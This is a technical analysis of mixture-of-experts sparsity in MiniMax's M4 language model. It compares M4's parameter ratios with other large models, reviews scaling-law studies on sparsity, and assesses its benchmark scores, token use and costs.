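Kimi K3.1 Pro very probably has the same design as K3. DeepSeek's stated cost covers only chip time, while Arcee's covers a whole project, so the two are not comparable.

Baidu says ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses less than 3 percent of them per token, so its ratio of total to active parameters is above 33 and could exceed M4's. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters, a ratio of 24. Alibaba said Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has more than 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not publish the number of active parameters. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a later version of GLM-5 and may differ from it in size.

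M4's expert ratio of 96 is one and a half times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the next highest among the trillion-parameter models in the table. Maverick has a higher expert ratio than M4 but is a much smaller model. M4's parameter ratio is only about a quarter higher than V4-Pro's. Its active parameter count is between V4-Pro's and K3's, and so is its training compute if all three were trained on similar amounts of data.

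### Sparser models learn more from the same compute

Several groups have trained families of small models to test whether greater sparsity helps. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple varied the total size and the share of inactive experts while holding training compute fixed. With no limit on total size, the loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best sparser models had more total parameters than the best denser ones, but fewer active parameters.

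Greater sparsity helps partly because a model that needs less computation per token can train on more tokens with the same total compute. With 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, M4 could train on about 50 trillion tokens, while a model with K3's active parameter count could train on about 32 trillion. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also reports that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter rises as experts are added. A developer that has run out of good data would therefore gain less from sparsity than these experiments suggest.

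The result changes when the total size is fixed. Making the model sparser then removes active parameters without adding capacity, and Abnar and colleagues found that the loss falls up to a certain level of sparsity and then rises. This case matters for MiniMax because it had limited HBM. The best level of sparsity is higher for larger models. Abnar and colleagues contradict themselves on how it changes with the compute budget. In their analysis, they conclude that a larger budget favors a less sparse model, but in their summary they state the reverse. The first conclusion is more plausible, since a developer with more compute can use more parameters per token and still train on enough data.

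*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant, 2025) measures the benefit as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the MoE model needs. The researchers trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they kept the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. The sparsest models, which used 0.8 percent of their experts, had the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The leverage also grew with the budget.

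They then tested a prediction on a larger model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.855 billion per token. After training on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, it had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tasks, with less than a seventh of the compute.

### What Ant's formula predicts for M4

Tian and colleagues fitted a formula for the leverage that depends on three quantities: A, the share of experts in use, counting shared experts; G, twice the width of the token vectors divided by the width of an expert; and C, the training compute. With their fitted values, and leaving out a negligible term, it is

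leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(−x)

x = 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

These logarithm bases reproduce the study's prediction of just over 7 for a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts, with G = 12 and 10²² FLOPs.

M4 uses 5 of 385 experts per layer, so A is 1.3 percent. If its experts are 5,120 numbers wide, G is 2 × 7,168 / 5,120 = 2.8. For pretraining with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the formula gives x ≈ 0.83 and a leverage of about 19, so M4 would have needed about a nineteenth as much compute as an equally good dense model.

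This number is too uncertain to rely on. M4's share of active experts is within the range Ant tested, but its compute is more than 60,000 times that of the largest runs in those experiments. At 10²² FLOPs, the same formula gives M4's design a leverage of about 8.

The formula is more useful for comparing versions of M4:

| Routed experts per layer | Total parameters (trillions) | Predicted leverage |
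|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 384 (M4) | 2.7 | 19 |
| 768 | 5.4 | 23 |

Doubling the experts from 192 to 384 raises the predicted leverage by 36 percent, and doubling them again raises it by 23 percent. The second doubling would add 2.7 trillion parameters, twice as many as the first. By this estimate, greater sparsity would still have helped MiniMax, but each further gain would have required much more memory. In Moonshot's smaller experiment, savings also continued up to the highest expert ratio, 64.

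Ant's results are less favorable to the size of M4's experts. The loss was lowest when G was around 8 to 12, which would make the experts much smaller than M4's. With G = 12, the predicted leverage would be 24 instead of 19. However, the best expert size was larger when load balance was poor, and M4's high expert ratio makes balance harder to achieve.

Some of M4's other choices are consistent with the study. Ant recommends a single shared expert for large training runs and found that a few dense layers at the start do little harm. It also found that performance changed little when attention took between 20 and 50 percent of the computation. M4's attention has about 44 percent of the active parameters. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that as compute grows, it helps to shift computation toward the experts, but less so in sparser models, which is a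 possible reason for a large attention share.

### Sparsity saves arithmetic but costs time

Abnar and colleagues did not account for memory and communication overhead, and Ant's leverage is based only on FLOPs. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), researchers at Amazon, included that overhead in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They fitted a formula for loss to about 150 training runs and combined it with a model of how fast a cluster trains each design. They define sparsity as the share of parameters a token does not use, which is 0.976 for M4.

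At a fixed number of FLOPs, the sparsest design again had the lowest loss. But on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each FLOP took up to 1.7 times as long in the sparsest design as in the least sparse one. For comparison, Moonshot needed 1.69 times as much compute at an expert ratio of 8 as at 48. The two studies cover different ranges, so the effects do not simply cancel, but a slowdown this large can offset much of what sparsity saves.

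Sarkar and colleagues then searched for the design with the lowest predicted loss for a given cluster and number of days. With 256 chips for 20 days, the best model used 14.5 billion parameters per token and had a sparsity of 0.956. It performed 36 percent fewer FLOPs than the design that used the chips most efficiently, yet reached a lower loss. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and periods of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between about 0.915 and 0.963 and did not tend to rise with the budget.

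That range corresponds to a parameter ratio of about 12 to 27. K3 is at its upper edge, while V4-Pro and M4 are above it. M4 isn't necessarily too sparse for the hardware MiniMax used. Amazon's machines link eight chips closely, and spreading experts over more than one machine slowed training. Systems that connect many more chips with fast links should suit sparser models better. The search also covered only training, so it didn't count the arithmetic that M4 saves whenever it generates text.

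Amazon's results support M4's large experts. Smaller experts reached a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs but left the chips idle. In most of the searches, the best experts were about 0.63 times as wide as the token vectors. Ant's best range, based on FLOPs alone, was 0.17 to 0.25. M4's experts are about 0.71 times as wide, close to the size that looks best when time is taken into account.

Sarkar and colleagues checked this with real training runs on the same type of chip. One model had 250 billion parameters and used 8.5 billion per token. The other had smaller experts and 126 billion parameters, and used 5.6 billion per token. Measured by FLOPs, the second model was ahead for much of the comparison, but the first used the chips about 20 percent more efficiently and moved ahead much earlier when measured by chip time. Because the models differed in size as well as expert width, the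 test supports the method more than any particular expert size.

### Extra experts help with facts more than with reasoning

A lower loss can help some tasks more than others. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reported that MoE models match dense models of the same total size on memory tasks but do worse on reasoning tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did as well as denser ones on most tasks but worse on reading comprehension.

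In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained 16-layer models, all on the same 125 billion tokens. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and used 2 to 16 of them for each token. Training loss fell as they added experts, and so did errors on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

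When the number of experts used per token stayed the same, adding more experts improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, only up to a point. After that, scores got worse even though training loss kept falling. Models with more active parameters could have more experts before this happened. Among models with few active parameters, the sparser ones did better on all the tests, but among larger ones, less sparse models did better at math.

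Nakamura and colleagues connect the decline to the amount of training data per total parameter. Math performance peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, while factual recall kept improving as parameters increased and tokens per parameter fell. For M4, 20 tokens per parameter would mean 55 trillion tokens. Its pretraining is assumed to have used 30 trillion to 100 trillion, or 11 to 36 per parameter, so M4 could be on either side of the peak. V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter.

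Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the disadvantage in these experiments. MiniMax relied on both, but the result may not apply to M4, because the models tested were far smaller and weaker and had much less reinforcement learning. The peak might also move with better data or more compute.

Other results are more favorable. Abnar and colleagues found that letting models write out their reasoning helped MoE models more than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters. Ling-mini-beta slightly outperformed its dense counterpart across Ant's tests. These results compare MoE models with dense ones, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared MoE models with different levels of sparsity. Both findings can be true, because a sparse model can beat a dense one that needs the same computation and still reason less well than a somewhat less sparse model.

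The study also found that changing the number of experts per token made almost no difference when the number of active parameters stayed constant. This suggests that M4 loses little by using four large routed experts instead of eight half as large, even though it has far fewer possible combinations of experts.

### The square-root rule

An informal rule of thumb says that an MoE model performs like a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters:

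equivalent dense size = √(total × active)

The geometric mean of M4's total and active parameter counts is √(2,740 × 66), or about 425 billion. The same calculation gives 538 billion for K3 and 280 billion for V4-Pro.

The rule works for some models. Dai and colleagues' model has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token, so the rule gives an equivalent size of 6.7 billion. Tian and colleagues describe the model's performance as comparable to a 7-billion-parameter dense model's. But for Ling-mini-beta the rule gives 3.9 billion, and the dense model it matched had 6.1 billion, more than one and a half times as many.

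The two estimates disagree much more for M4. A leverage of 19, taken literally, would make M4 equivalent to a dense model of about 1.25 trillion parameters trained on the same data, nearly three times the square-root estimate. Neither estimate has been tested anywhere near M4's scale.

The rule leaves out training data, compute, expert size and routing quality. It also treats total and active parameters as interchangeable, so a version of M4 with twice as many total parameters and half as many active ones would still have an equivalent size of 425 billion. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would store more facts but might do worse on reasoning, so no single dense size would match it on both.

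Better data and training can make up for a much smaller equivalent size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has an equivalent size of about 94 billion parameters by this formula, not counting its lookup tables, yet before post-training it roughly matched V4-Pro, whose equivalent size is 280 billion.

### How M4 performs

M4 scores 47 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the most useful independent result so far. The index combines nine tests, including coding, factual knowledge and scientific work. According to 虎嗅网, M4 ties with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, behind 11 closed models.

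Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* (2026) ranks M4 41st of 99 models in its price range, where the median score is 43. The lower rank probably comes from counting different versions and settings of the same model separately. The page classifies M4 as proprietary because MiniMax has not released the weights.

The three-point difference between M3 and M4 on LabIndex doesn't by itself show how much M4 improved. M3's score of 44 is from version 4.1 of the index, while M4's is from version 5.0.2, which has a different set of tests.

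MiniMax's own comparison is more flattering. Park reports that M4 came first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks, with K3.1 Pro ahead on the other three. The best closed models remain well ahead on difficult programming tasks:

| Benchmark | MiniMax M4 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33.0 | 48.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 44.0 | 73.3 |

Some of MiniMax's comparisons used different conditions for different models. On Code Arena, M4's score came from an automatic evaluation, while its competitors' scores came from human votes. Fable 5.2's result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, came from a different set of tasks. MiniMax's M3.1-Flash graded two finance benchmarks, and a model may give higher scores to answers in the style of its own family. These problems affect only a few of the 30 results, but MiniMax also chose which benchmarks to include. The tie on the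 Artificial Analysis index is better evidence of how M4 and K3.1 Pro compare than the count of 27 wins.

M4 generated 143 million tokens on the index, about twice the median of 71.1 million for comparable models. It took 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes, even though it outputs 146 tokens per second. The reviewer for 虎嗅网 found that M4 usually took ten minutes or more to make a web page.

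The extra tokens offset part of the computation that sparsity saves. With 66 billion active parameters and twice the median number of output tokens, M4 does about as much arithmetic to write its answers as a model with 133 billion active parameters that writes the median number. A fair comparison of efficiency therefore has to count the computation for a whole task, because the number of active parameters indicates only the computation per token.

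Low prices partly make up for this. M4's output tokens cost $3.10 per million, against a median of $10, so twice the median number of tokens at M4's price still costs less than two-thirds as much as the median number at the median price. Artificial Analysis puts the total cost at $1.74 per task, most of which is probably for input. The tests used 13.9 billion input tokens, about 97 times the number of output tokens. Even if all the input had been billed at the cached price, it would have cost about $695, compared with $443 for the output. For this kind of work, M4's low price for cached input matters more to customers than its low number of active parameters.

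### Why the scores cannot isolate the effect of sparsity

M4 and K3.1 Pro have almost the same total size and the same reported index score, but M4 uses 37 percent fewer parameters per token. The two models also differ in training data, attention, expert size, reinforcement learning and how much they write when answering, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that MiniMax's sparser design gets the same result from less computation.

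Reinforcement learning may be the largest of these differences. MiniMax calls it the "core engine" behind M4's gains, and Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro by giving K3 substantially more of it. Better training tasks or scoring rules could raise a model's coding benchmark scores more than a different number of experts would. Sparsity may also have helped indirectly, by letting MiniMax generate more training attempts with the same chips. In the scores, that benefit would look like an effect of reinforcement learning.

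Comparing M4 with M3 has the same problem. M4 is also both larger and sparser than M3, so even a fair test would combine the effects of size and sparsity. The gap between M4 and Fable 5.2 is no better as evidence of what sparsity does, since Anthropic has not published Fable's size or design.

A clean test of sparsity would train several models on the same data with the same compute, changing only the number of experts, and then give each the same reinforcement learning. MiniMax's earlier test of expert size was similarly controlled, but it used small models. Pretraining one more model of M4's size would cost $9 million to $61 million by the earlier estimate, so developers extrapolate from small models.

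Once MiniMax publishes the weights, outsiders could run M4 with two or eight routed experts per token instead of four and measure how its answers change. This test would take little compute and would show how strongly M4 depends on the number of experts it was trained to use, but not how good M4 would have been if MiniMax had trained it with a different number.
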